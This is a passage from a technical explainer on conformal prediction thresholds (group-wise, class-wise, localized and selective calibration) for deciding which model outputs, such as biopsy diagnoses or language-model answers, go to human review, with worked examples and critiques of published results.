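The hybrid policy raises the threshold for groups whose coverage was too low and leaves it unchanged for groups whose coverage was above target. It misses about as many errors as fully separate calibration and requires slightly less review. A designer who mainly cares about missed errors might prefer it.

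The choice of groups affects whose coverage improves. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues calibrated by sex alone, coverage for men rose from 86% to 90%, but coverage for people aged 60 and over stayed at 82%.

### Sampling error in small groups

The heart study had about 88,000 people outside its training and test data, and only six groups to calibrate. Most schemes have far less data. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite threshold.

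A threshold set from nine cases is still unreliable, because its true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. For a group with 50 cases, coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution.

| Calibration cases in group | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9 points | 23% |
| 50 | 90% | 4 points | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 point | under 0.1% |

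With many groups, some will have low coverage by chance. If a hospital calibrates twelve groups on 50 cases each, the chance that at least one has true coverage below 85% is about three in four. Separate calibration then replaces a systematic coverage gap, which affects the same group every time, with a random one that could affect any group.

This helps explain a result in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* that appears to count strongly against separate calibration. The study predicts how 4,591 Americans answered a five-level question about the impact of AI, and divides them into twelve groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 people per group for calibration. Across 100 random splits of the data, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points with a shared threshold and 14.7 with separate ones. The average prediction set also grew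 from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. The paper concludes that naive group-specific calibration isn't a reliable way to fix unfairness.

But the paper's figures also indicate that separate calibration removed the systematic shortfalls in coverage, as the theorem guarantees. Averaged over the 100 splits, group coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with the shared threshold and from 89.7% to 93.5% with separate ones. Coverage for Black college graduates, the lowest under the shared threshold, rose to 92.5%. The spread between groups within any single split got wider because thresholds based on a few dozen people are noisy.

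The test data also add noise. The smallest group had about 31 test respondents per split, so its measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 5 points even if true coverage were 90%. The largest gap among twelve such groups would be wide under any method. Still, a hospital calibrates once, not 100 times, so the spread within one split is closer to what its patients would experience.

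The paper also tests a compromise that pulls each group's threshold towards the shared one:

threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × shared threshold, with w = n_g/(n_g + 50).

A group of 45 people gets w = 0.47, and a group of 355 gets w = 0.88. The average gap within a split was 13.3 points, about the same as with the shared threshold, but the long-run range narrowed to 89.5–92.9%. On these data the compromise looks better than either extreme, although it loses the formal guarantee for each group.

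### Separate thresholds for classes

A pathologist can look up whether a patient has been treated before, but not whether a new biopsy is cancer. Class-conditional calibration doesn't require knowing the true class, because it tests each candidate label against that label's own threshold. "Cancer" goes into the prediction set if its score is at or below the threshold computed from calibration biopsies that were cancer. As in the passport-photo scheme, this limits the share of dangerous cases that escape review to α, but the error rate among accepted answers still depends on how common each class is.

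The method becomes less practical when there are many classes. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) show why one might still want it. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a shared threshold gave 89.8% coverage overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs. They also compared three ways of calibrating. The table shows their ImageNet results at α = 0.1, with one minus the probability as the score. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

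| Calibration images per class (average) | Shared: gap | Labels per set | One per class: gap | Labels per set | Clustered: gap | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 354 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 23 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Classes with too few images explain the figure of 354 labels. The average is ten images per class, but if the counts vary as random draws do, about a third of the 1,000 classes have fewer than nine. Those classes have infinite thresholds, so their labels go into every set, and a review scheme would flag every case.

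Clustering pools classes that have similar score distributions. The method first splits the calibration data in two. It uses the first part to summarize each class by the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles of its scores, then groups classes with similar percentiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It uses the second part to compute one threshold per cluster. A water jug and a ladle might share a threshold because they are equally hard for the model to classify, even if they look nothing alike.

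The coverage guarantee is exact for each cluster but only approximate for each class. Suppose that, at every cut-off, the share of scores below it differs by at most ε between any two classes in a cluster. Then every class in that cluster has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε, though ε is unknown in practice.

Classes with too few examples to cluster reliably go into a leftover group, which Ding and colleagues call the null cluster, and use the shared threshold. This is statistically sensible but awkward for oversight, because a shared threshold tends to work worst for the rarest classes. If one of them is a fatal disease, the only real repair is to collect more examples of it.

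Ding and colleagues recommend a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten calibration cases, clustering when most have about 20 or more, and one threshold per class when even the rarest has about 100. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs with very unequal classes, one threshold per class still gave sets averaging 55 labels when there were 75 images per class on average. Clustering reduced the average set to 3.8 labels, though its coverage gap was slightly larger (5.3 points against 4.8).

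### Groups that overlap

A man over 60 belongs to two groups, men and over-60s. Mondrian calibration can handle him only if the hospital makes a separate group for every combination of attributes, and ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 combinations. Barber and colleagues' method uses the largest threshold among his groups, which can make the prediction sets larger than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a more economical method by rewriting conditional coverage as a set of weighted averages. Let f be a function that gives each input a weight. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

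E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. No useful method can satisfy this for every f, but one can satisfy it for a limited collection F. If F contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If F also contains the function that is 1 for men and 0 for women, the condition requires the right coverage among men too.

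The thresholds come from quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile instead of an average. It uses the pinball loss. For a threshold θ and a score S,

ℓ(θ, S) = (1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.1, a score above the threshold costs nine times as much per unit of distance as a score below it, so the cheapest single threshold has about 10% of the scores above it. Ordinary conformal prediction amounts to this calculation with one threshold for everyone. Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold vary with the input, as a function g from the collection F, and choose the g that minimizes

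ℓ(g(X₁), S₁) + … + ℓ(g(Xₙ), Sₙ) + ℓ(g(Xₙ₊₁), S).

The first n terms are for the calibration cases. The last is for the new case, where S is the score of a candidate answer. The candidate goes into the set if S ≤ g(Xₙ₊₁). Gibbs and colleagues proved that, in a slightly trimmed version of the set, if one score is too high to be included, so are all higher scores. It is therefore enough to search for a single cut-off, without a new fit for every candidate.

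Here is an invented example with two overlapping groups. The threshold is

g = β₀ + β₁ (if over 60) + β₂ (if a man),

and the fit, to 1,000 patients, gives β₀ = 0.50, β₁ = 0.20 and β₂ = 0.10.

| | Patients | Threshold | Scores above threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 60 | 250 | 0.50 | 35 | 86% |
| Women over 60 | 250 | 0.70 | 15 | 94% |
| Men up to 60 | 250 | 0.60 | 15 | 94% |
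| Men over 60 | 250 | 0.80 | 35 | 86% |

Of the 500 patients over 60, 50 have scores above their threshold. Raising β₁ by a tiny amount would reduce the loss by 0.9 units for each of those 50 and increase it by 0.1 units for each of the other 450. Both changes total 45, so moving β₁ would not reduce the total loss. The same calculation applies to β₂ and the 500 men, and to β₀ and all 1,000 patients. At the minimum, each named group therefore has 90% of its scores at or below the threshold. The new case is included in the fit in the same way as the others, so the guarantee applies to it too.

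Men over 60 still have only 86% coverage because nobody named them as a group. Adding a fourth coefficient for them would fix this, and the method would then give the same four thresholds as Mondrian calibration, apart from small-sample details. The advantage of regression is that the designer can choose which combinations get their own coefficient.

For every named group G, coverage is at least 1 − α. If scores have no ties, it is also at most

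1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

With three groups and 1,000 calibration cases, the upper limit for a group that makes up a tenth of patients is about 93%. This limit loosens as the designer names more groups and as the groups get smaller.

Gibbs and colleagues tried the method on data about violent crime in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration. They asked for correct coverage when communities are weighted by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. The method achieved this, whereas ordinary conformal prediction met only its overall target. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest shares of each group, although the researchers hadn't named those communities separately. But the method's diagnostics showed under-coverage in communities with older populations and over-coverage in those with high incomes. The researchers had deliberately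 given age and income weaker protection.

Bairaktari and colleagues extend this approach to overlapping groups that depend on the right answer as well as the input, such as toxic comments that mention religion. When a record doesn't show which group a case belongs to, their method can use an estimated probability of membership instead. Their main version fits the regression once, without the new case, which makes it much faster. In a test on online comments with 16 overlapping groups, their method had the most even coverage once there were more than about 500 calibration cases per group on average. With 250, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately did better.

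### Filtering claims in language-model answers

A comparable study of language models, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), addresses false claims in long answers. Its method, MACI, splits each answer into separate claims and deletes the doubtful ones. Coverage here means the probability that every remaining claim is true. MACI combines three language models' estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. It then sorts the claims from most to least likely and multiplies their probabilities in that order, keeping claims while the running product stays above a threshold. Four claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give running products of 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.8 would keep the first three. (The full method randomizes at the boundary.) Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for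 each group of questions.

On a set of medical questions with an 80% coverage target, an earlier method with one shared threshold reached 73% coverage on the answers most at risk of false claims. MACI, which calibrates each group separately, reached 80%. It also kept 64% of the claims in those answers, compared with 6% for the earlier method. Separate calibration accounts for the better coverage but probably not for most of the extra claims, because MACI also uses a better score. At a stricter target of 95%, MACI kept only 26% of the claims in the high-risk group.

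Noh and colleagues also tested a method that builds on Gibbs and colleagues' quantile regression. At the same 80% target, it reached 76% on medical questions that ask for information and 85% on those that ask what to do. Its thresholds depend on simple features of the question and answer, and Noh and colleagues argue that those features don't capture the groups well.

This evidence is of limited use for designing a review scheme because the answers came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and the system deletes doubtful claims instead of sending them to a person. The group guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. When Noh and colleagues put easier questions in the calibration data and harder ones in the test data, coverage at the 80% target fell to between 65% and 77% in the three risk groups, even though each group had its own threshold.

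## Can the threshold adapt when the groups are not known?

Separate calibration protects only the groups that someone has named. A hospital may suspect that its model does worse on some patients without knowing what those patients have in common. Local methods don't need named groups because they compute a threshold for each new case from the calibration cases most similar to it. How well this works depends on whether the cases a method treats as similar are about equally hard for the model.

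### Weighting calibration cases by similarity

Suppose a hospital has 14 calibration biopsies from patients aged 40, 43, 46 and so on up to 79, and that their scores, in order of age, are 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.28, 0.25, 0.45, 0.35, 0.62, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.72. With α = 0.2, the shared threshold is the twelfth smallest score, 0.62, and only the two oldest patients have scores above it.

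A new patient is 74 years old. The model gives "benign" a probability of 0.72, "low-grade" 0.25 and "high-grade" 0.03. Under the shared threshold, the set contains only "benign", so the biopsy is not sent for human review.

*Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) introduced a method that gives more weight to calibration cases near the new case. Its basic form has four steps.

1. Choose a similarity rule. A simple one gives a weight of 1 to every case within a distance h of the new case and 0 to the rest. A smoother one uses exp(−distance²/2h²). The number h is the bandwidth.
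2. Give the new case a weight as well, and treat its score as infinite, because nobody knows its right answer yet.
3. Divide all the weights by their total.
4. Go up the scores from the smallest, adding the weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. That score is the threshold.

With a bandwidth of 8 years, five calibration patients are close enough to count, so they and the new patient each get a weight of 1/6. The sum of the weights first reaches 80% at the fifth score, 0.80. A label now needs a probability of only 0.20 to enter the set, so the set becomes "benign, low-grade" and a pathologist reviews the biopsy.

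In this basic form, the method can miss its target even on average. Guan gives an example with a 90% target. Nine in eleven cases are easy, with scores of zero, and sit at position 0. The rest are hard, with one in eleven at −1 and one in eleven at 1. With a bandwidth of 1.5, the neighbours of a hard case are 90% easy cases, so its threshold is close to zero and its set almost never contains the right answer. Coverage falls to nine in eleven, or 82%, and all the misses are hard cases. A very small bandwidth can instead make the threshold infinite, because the new case's own weight can exceed α.

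Guan restores marginal coverage by adjusting the level at which the sum stops. The method centres a neighbourhood on every case, old and new, and looks for a level at which at least 1 − α of the cases score at or below their own local threshold. This restores coverage because the new case is treated the same way as all the others.

Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, found that Guan's method is equivalent to a form of conformal prediction with a different score, the weighted share of a case's neighbours that have lower original scores. In the biopsy example, a label with an original score of 0.55 would get a new score of 2/6 for the 74-year-old but 6/7 for a 50-year-old, because 0.55 is unusually high among younger patients but not among older ones.

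The correction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. Guan's method often improves local coverage in practice, but Hore and Barber note that nobody has proved this without assuming that the data vary smoothly.

### Centring the weights on a random point

Hore and Barber's own method, randomly localized conformal prediction, changes the basic form only by drawing a random point near the new case and centring the weights there.

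1. Draw the point from the similarity rule itself. With the simple rule and a bandwidth of 8 years, the point for a 74-year-old is equally likely to be anywhere from 66 to 82.
2. Weight every case, including the new one, by its similarity to the random point.
3. Compute the weighted threshold as before, with the new case's weight on an infinite score.

The change makes the rank argument work again. Suppose the random point is 72, so the window runs from 64 to 80. Any patient in that window was equally likely to produce this point, so the new patient is like a random draw from patients aged 64 to 80. So are the calibration patients in the window, and they and the new patient are therefore exchangeable. In Guan's basic form, the new patient always sits in the middle of the window and the others don't. Hore and Barber's result, for any similarity rule that defines a probability density, is

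P(right answer is in the set | random point) ≥ 1 − α.

Averaging over the random points gives marginal coverage, with no further correction.

The table shows every possible result for the 74-year-old. At α = 0.2, a window needs at least four calibration patients to produce a finite threshold.

| Bandwidth | Random point | Calibration patients in window | Threshold | Set | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
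| 8 years | 66–68 | 5 | 0.62 | benign | 12.5% |
| 8 years | 68–78 | 4 to 6 | 0.80 | benign, low-grade | 62.5% |
| 8 years | 78–82 | 2 or 3 | infinite | all three | 25% |
| 3 years | 71–77 | at most 3 | infinite | all three | 100% |

The shorter bandwidth always sends this patient to review, but only because there is too little data. A very long bandwidth would almost always include all 14 calibration patients and bring back the shared threshold of 0.62. With a bandwidth of 8 years, the method adapts. A 50-year-old with the same three probabilities always gets "benign" alone, while the 74-year-old usually goes to a pathologist.

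The 74-year-old still has a one in eight chance of skipping review because of where the random point falls. Two runs on the same biopsy can therefore disagree, which is awkward for an oversight scheme. Staff can't redraw the point until the flag goes away, because choosing among draws breaks the guarantee.

In Hore and Barber's simulations, the width of a prediction interval varied with the random draw by up to 20–25% of its average. They tried averaging over many draws, but this guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, and in practice the intervals were often far too wide. They leave open how to remove the randomness in a better way.

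### Which regions the guarantee protects

Coverage given the random point is not coverage for the patient. A window from 64 to 80 can reach its 80% by covering everyone under 75 and missing most of those over 75. The impossibility theorems rule out a useful guarantee for each individual input, but Hore and Barber do prove one for regions. With the simple similarity rule, coverage among cases in a region B is at least

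1 − α − (share of B's cases that lie within 2h of its edge).

Suppose patients are spread evenly between ages 50 and 70, and α = 0.1. With a bandwidth of half a year, a tenth of them are within a year of an edge, so coverage in this age range is at least 80%. With a bandwidth of 8 years, all of them are within 16 years of an edge, so the bound gives no coverage guarantee.

The protected regions are therefore large and compact compared with the bandwidth. Nobody has to list them in advance, which is an advantage over Mondrian calibration. But the bound does little for a group scattered among other cases, because almost all of that group lies at an edge. Confident errors are probably often scattered this way, each surrounded by similar cases that the model gets right. The bound also doesn't help a group defined by something missing from the record, such as which laboratory prepared the slide.

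### Why neighbours run out

Each additional measurement makes close neighbours rarer. If a case has d measurements, the number of calibration cases within a distance h is roughly proportional to h^d. The table applies Hore and Barber's bound to a ball-shaped region with evenly spread cases. It shows what it takes to lose at most 5 points of coverage and still have about nine calibration cases in a typical window, the minimum for a finite threshold at α = 0.1.

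| Measurements per case | Bandwidth, as share of the region's radius | Calibration cases needed in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 360 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 56,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15 million |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.6 trillion |

These figures come from a worst-case bound, and real coverage can be much better. But a designer with detailed records has to choose between narrow windows, which flag nearly everything, and wide ones, which give all calibration cases similar weights and so bring back the shared threshold.

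Hore and Barber tested their method and Guan's on simulated data with up to 50 measurements per case and 2,000 calibration cases. They widened the bandwidth as they added measurements, to keep the effective number of neighbours at 50. They then compared coverage in the half of the data nearest the centre with coverage in the outer half. Except with very few measurements, coverage in each half was about one percentage point off the 90% target with their method and about three points off with Guan's.

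This is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 such measurements, the nearest of 2,000 cases is typically almost three-quarters as far away as an average one, so even the nearest cases are not very similar. The noise in this simulation is also a sum over all the measurements, so cases differ less in difficulty as the number of measurements grows. A rough calculation suggests that with 50 measurements, a shared threshold would also be within about a point of the target in both halves.

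Their test on real data involved predicting the age of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, from only sex and four body measurements. Coverage was about equal for males, females and infants with the random method, but varied a lot with Guan's. The similarity rule counted two animals as alike only if they had the same sex, so the researchers had in effect defined those three groups themselves.

The similarity rule matters as much as the bandwidth. If difficulty depends on age, adding ten irrelevant blood tests to the distance measure fills the neighbourhood with patients of the wrong age. Guan suggests measuring distance in a small number of dimensions that capture how the scores vary, but treats finding those dimensions as a separate problem.

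### Learning which cases are alike

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the Alzheimer's audit) presents a method that learns the similarity rule from data. The method treats two cases as alike if their nonconformity scores follow similar distributions, even if the cases themselves look different.

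The method learns a few typical score distributions, F₁ to F_K, and a set of weights for each case that says how much it resembles each type. The weights come from averaging over several random draws of a hidden description of the case, which is the "stochastic" part. The predicted score distribution for a case x is

F(s | x) = w₁(x)F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)F_K(s).

The method replaces each label's score with its percentile in this distribution, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction on the percentiles. For example, suppose 98% of an easy type's scores are below 0.55, but only 50% of a hard type's are. A label with a score of 0.55 is at the 93rd percentile for a case that is 90% easy type, and at the 60th for a case that is 80% hard type. A percentile threshold of 90 therefore excludes the label from the first case's prediction set and includes it in the second's.

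Zhong and colleagues prove that marginal coverage holds however badly the method has learned the distributions. They also prove that coverage in any group G is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of percentiles in G and in the whole population. If the learned distributions are within ε of the truth everywhere, Δ is at most 2ε. But nobody knows ε, and estimating Δ requires labelled cases from the group. The same inequality holds for ordinary conformal prediction with the original scores, so only experiments can show whether the new method is better.

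The main clinical test used MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with a 90% coverage target. Judging by the set sizes, the task was to sort admissions into three classes by how soon the patient reached intensive care. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's coverage and 90%, for groups defined by race, sex and insurance. The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 runs.

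| Method | Overall coverage | Labels per set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 90.8% ± 10.6 | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 27.1 |
| Randomly localized | 92.5% ± 2.8 | 1.35 ± 0.10 | 1.7 |
| FaReG (searches for under-covered groups) | 90.2% ± 0.1 | 1.17 ± 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Stochastic grouping | 90.1% ± 0.1 | 1.11 ± 0.001 | 0.8 |

The first row is hard to believe. With thousands of calibration cases, a shared threshold's coverage should vary by about a point or less between runs, not by 10.6 points. If only 9.2% of all sets miss, an average gap of 27 points between two groups is possible only if the smaller group makes up at most about 17% of patients, which can't be true of men and women. So the improvement over a shared threshold is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

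Results on two other medical datasets look more realistic. For photographs of skin lesions, stochastic grouping reduced the gap from 7.3 to 6.0 points while the sets stayed about the same size. For chest X-rays, the gap barely changed, from 1.24 to 1.21 points.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that local methods often produce larger and less stable sets. In the hospital records, the randomly localized sets were indeed 10% larger than those with a shared threshold, and they grew to 1.65 labels when the sample had only 2,000 cases. On two of the other datasets, however, they were smaller (1.22 labels against 2.17 for nursery-school applications, and 2.31 against 2.89 for breast-tissue images). The instability was more consistent across datasets. On the nursery-school data, for example, overall coverage had a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, compared with 0.7 for stochastic grouping.

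Their explanation for the larger sets doesn't fit Hore and Barber's randomized method, which uses a single neighbourhood. Their description of the method as taking the largest threshold among all the neighbourhoods that contain a case instead matches Barber and colleagues' earlier method for restricted groups.

The most useful result for a designer is that the size of the gap depends on how similarity between cases is defined. When Zhong and colleagues grouped cases by raw features instead of learned score behaviour, the gap rose from 0.8 to 4.1 points on the hospital records and from 6.2 to 12.4 points on the breast-tissue images.

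If no set is empty, an average of 1.11 labels per set means that at least 89% of these patients' cases have a single label, so a review scheme would accept them. Under the ceiling for singletons, up to about 11% of the accepted answers could be wrong, with the errors spread fairly across the groups.

### A threshold for each prompt

The same problem arises with language models, because a single threshold works poorly across easy and hard prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) sets a different threshold for each prompt. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, samples several answers from the model, and a second model, the verifier, gives better answers lower scores. The method keeps the answers that score at or below the prompt's threshold. Coverage here means that at least one kept answer is correct.

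The threshold comes from the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues developed for overlapping groups, with measures of difficulty in place of group membership. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the measure is the average verifier score T of five sampled answers, and the threshold is a quadratic function of T. A prompt whose answers all get low verifier scores gets a looser threshold, so more of its answers stay in the set.

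The proof covers only weighted averages over prompts. For GSM8K, the weights can be any non-negative quadratic function of T. For instance, if prompts are weighted by T², so that harder ones count more, weighted coverage is still at least 1 − α. But no quadratic function is positive for the hardest fifth of the prompts and zero for the rest, so the theorem doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for that fifth.

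Ye and colleagues also offer a version with a safety margin, whose guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. They call this guarantee conditional, meaning conditional on the calibration data, so it still holds only on average over all prompts.

The table gives their GSM8K results with Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, at a 95% target. The worst group is whichever of five difficulty bands had the lowest coverage.

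| Method | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Shared threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Threshold by difficulty, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, full sets with safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

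Letting the threshold depend on difficulty raised coverage in the worst group by almost 9 points, but coverage there stayed below 95%. A fitted threshold without the conformal correction did equally well. The correction did help in a simulation with ten difficulty bands and a 90% target, where it raised coverage in the worst band from 84.3% to 88.7%.

The simpler method of keeping only the top-ranked answer gave 86.5% coverage in the worst group. The new method's 2-point advantage over this is about as large as its standard deviation between runs.

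Much of the drop from 4.73 answers to 2.35 comes from a separate step that the coverage theorem doesn't include. The method takes the accepted answers in the order the model produced them and discards those after the best-scoring one. If the best-scoring answer is wrong, this can discard the correct one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the shortened sets had 76.2% coverage against an 80% target. Coverage in the worse of two difficulty groups was 65.4%, about the same as with a shared threshold (65.1%). The full sets with the safety margin reached 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group, but kept 1.72 answers on average instead of 1.21.

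Ye and colleagues didn't test the method as a flag for human review, and set size could mislead if used as one. The sets contain sampled answers, several of which may give the same solution in different words, so a set of five doesn't necessarily indicate doubt. The difficulty measure also depends on the verifier. If the model repeats a wrong answer and the verifier scores it highly, the prompt is treated as easy and gets a strict threshold, and the wrong answer may be all that remains in the set. Trust scores use information from outside the model's stated confidence, but this method gets both its threshold and its scores from the same verifier.

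## Can the guarantee be made to apply to the accepted cases?

Separate and local thresholds spread coverage more evenly across patients or prompts, but the error rate among accepted answers can still far exceed α, because acceptance favours cases with confident predictions. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), which analysed a drug-discovery dataset at α = 0.01. Of the compounds whose prediction set contained only "active", more than 30% were not active. By the ceiling for singletons, such sets made up at most about 3% of all compounds (0.01/0.3), so their errors barely affected overall coverage.

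The rank argument fails for these compounds because it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. An accepted case is not exchangeable with them, because the calibration set also includes many cases that the system would have flagged.

### Calibrating on cases that would have been accepted

The guarantee can easily be made to apply to the accepted cases if the decision to flag depends only on the case itself. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, start with a rule that sends some cases to an expert, such as those the expert is known to handle better than the model. They remove every calibration case that the rule would send to the expert and compute the threshold from the rest. This is Mondrian calibration with the accepted cases as the group, so coverage among them is at least 1 − α.

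A conformal flag treats calibration cases and new cases differently, because its threshold is set using the calibration cases and their answers but not the new case. Jin and Ren's method, JOMI (joint Mondrian conformal inference), removes this asymmetry for each accepted new case by swapping it with calibration cases.

1. Assume that one of the candidate labels is right.
2. Swap the new case with a calibration case. The new case joins the calibration set with its assumed label, and the calibration case takes its place as the case to be decided.
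3. Rerun the whole flagging procedure. If the system accepts the calibration case in its new position, put that case in the reference set. Do this for every calibration case.
4. Compute a threshold from the scores in the reference set, by the usual rule. The candidate label enters the new prediction set if its score is at or below this threshold.
5. Repeat for the other labels.

The 19 calibration biopsies from the first example show why the procedure has to be rerun. At α = 0.1, the threshold was the eighteenth score, 0.70. Suppose the biopsy with that score had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the pathologist chose the second label. Its set contains two labels, so a simple filter that keeps only the accepted calibration cases would discard it. Swapping it with a new biopsy whose assumed label scores 0.25 lowers the eighteenth score to 0.62. A label then needs a probability of at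 least 0.38, and the set shrinks to a single wrong label. JOMI therefore keeps this biopsy and counts its error, which the simple filter would miss.

With a large calibration set, a swap rarely changes the outcome, so the reference set is close to the accepted calibration cases. Suppose the system would accept 300 of 1,000 calibration biopsies, 240 labeled correctly and 60 incorrectly. The true label scores at most 0.70 in each of the 240 and more than 0.70 in each of the 60. The new threshold is the 271st smallest of the 300 scores, which is the 31st smallest among the errors. If that score is 0.85, any label with a probability of at least 0.15 enters the prediction set. Coverage among accepted biopsies rises from 80% to 90%.

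In general, Jin and Ren prove that

P(right answer is in the new set | case accepted) ≥ 1 − α,

for any flagging procedure that ignores the order of the calibration cases.

But the new sets may contain several labels, which is a problem for an oversight scheme. Suppose only 150 of the 300 biopsies still have a single label, and the hospital sends the other 150 to a pathologist after all. This is a second selection, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. All 30 remaining misses could be among the 150 single-label cases, which would make 20% of the unreviewed diagnoses wrong, the same as before. JOMI is more useful when the recomputed set is the output, such as a range for how long a patient will stay in hospital.

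Jin and Ren tested this with records of intensive-care stays, using 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They built ordinary conformal intervals for the length of stay, then selected the patients whose interval was at most five days wide, imitating a scheme that trusts narrow intervals. The original intervals under-covered these patients. JOMI widened the intervals and brought coverage to the target. The paper shows the results only as curves, so the size of the shortfall is hard to state. The original intervals also under-covered patients selected because their interval ended before day six, at small α.

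Selection can raise coverage as well as lower it. Among about 41,000 compounds screened for activity against HIV, ordinary prediction sets built with the cumulative-probability score over-covered the compounds with the highest predicted activity and under-covered those with the lowest. With a score based directly on the label's probability, the pattern reversed.

JOMI can also handle a fixed review capacity. If staff can check only 50 of the day's 200 cases, and the system accepts the 150 in which the model is most confident, whether a case is accepted depends on the other cases that day. The reference set then consists of the calibration cases in which the model is more confident than in any of the 50 that went to staff.

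### The error rate in a batch

Other methods control the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of accepted cases whose sets miss the right answer. The FCR is Bai and Jin's selective deployment risk with a loss of 1 for each miss.

A batch with no accepted cases counts as zero, which makes the FCR misleading for small batches. For a fixed rule and independent cases, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, show that

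FCR = (error rate among accepted cases) × P(the system accepts at least one case in the batch).

Suppose a system accepts one case in ten, and half of the accepted answers are wrong. If cases arrive one at a time, the FCR is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which looks safe. This is the probability that a case is both accepted and wrong, which ordinary conformal prediction already keeps below α. If cases arrive in batches of 50, the FCR is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or almost 50%.

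*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) lets the user define which sets are informative enough to report, for example those with at most one label. Its method, InfoSP, finds the largest k such that at least k of the m new cases have an informative set at error level αk/m. It reports sets only for those cases, built at that stricter level.

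This uses the ceiling for singletons in reverse. With 100 new biopsies and α = 0.1, accepting 40 means building the sets at an error level of 0.04. About four of the 100 sets would then miss the right label, and even if all four were accepted, they would make up only 10% of the 40. When few cases qualify, the error level must be very low. Accepting five biopsies would require a level of 0.005, which needs at least 199 calibration cases.

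In May 2026, Solomon and colleagues published a less cautious method that estimates the error rate among accepted cases directly. When the system either accepts the model's top label or abstains, the method becomes a cut-off t on that label's probability. With n calibration cases and m new ones, the estimate is

((wrong calibration answers above t, plus 1) / (n + 1)) / (new cases above t / m).

The method uses the lowest t for which this estimate is at most α. Here is an invented example with 999 calibration cases, 200 new cases and α = 0.1.

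| Cut-off | Wrong calibration answers above it | New cases above it | Estimated error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 79 | 120 | 13.3% |
| 0.75 | 59 | 104 | 11.5% |
| 0.80 | 39 | 90 | 8.9% |

If no other cut-off below 0.80 qualifies, the system accepts 90 cases and sends 110 to review. Unlike JOMI, this method gives a guarantee for the single labels that the system acts on.

The proof requires the system to have the whole batch before it decides. For cases that arrive one by one, Solomon and colleagues offer a version that takes both counts from the calibration data. It performed almost identically to the batch version in their simulations, but its finite-sample guarantee covers only the joint rate. The stronger guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, under further conditions.

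In a simulation with ten classes and a 5% error target, reporting ordinary conformal sets whenever they were informative produced error rates above the target across a broad range of difficulty, while the new method stayed within it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the ordinary sets happened to stay within a 10% target, but reporting the model's top class produced an error rate far above it.

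### Language models as judges

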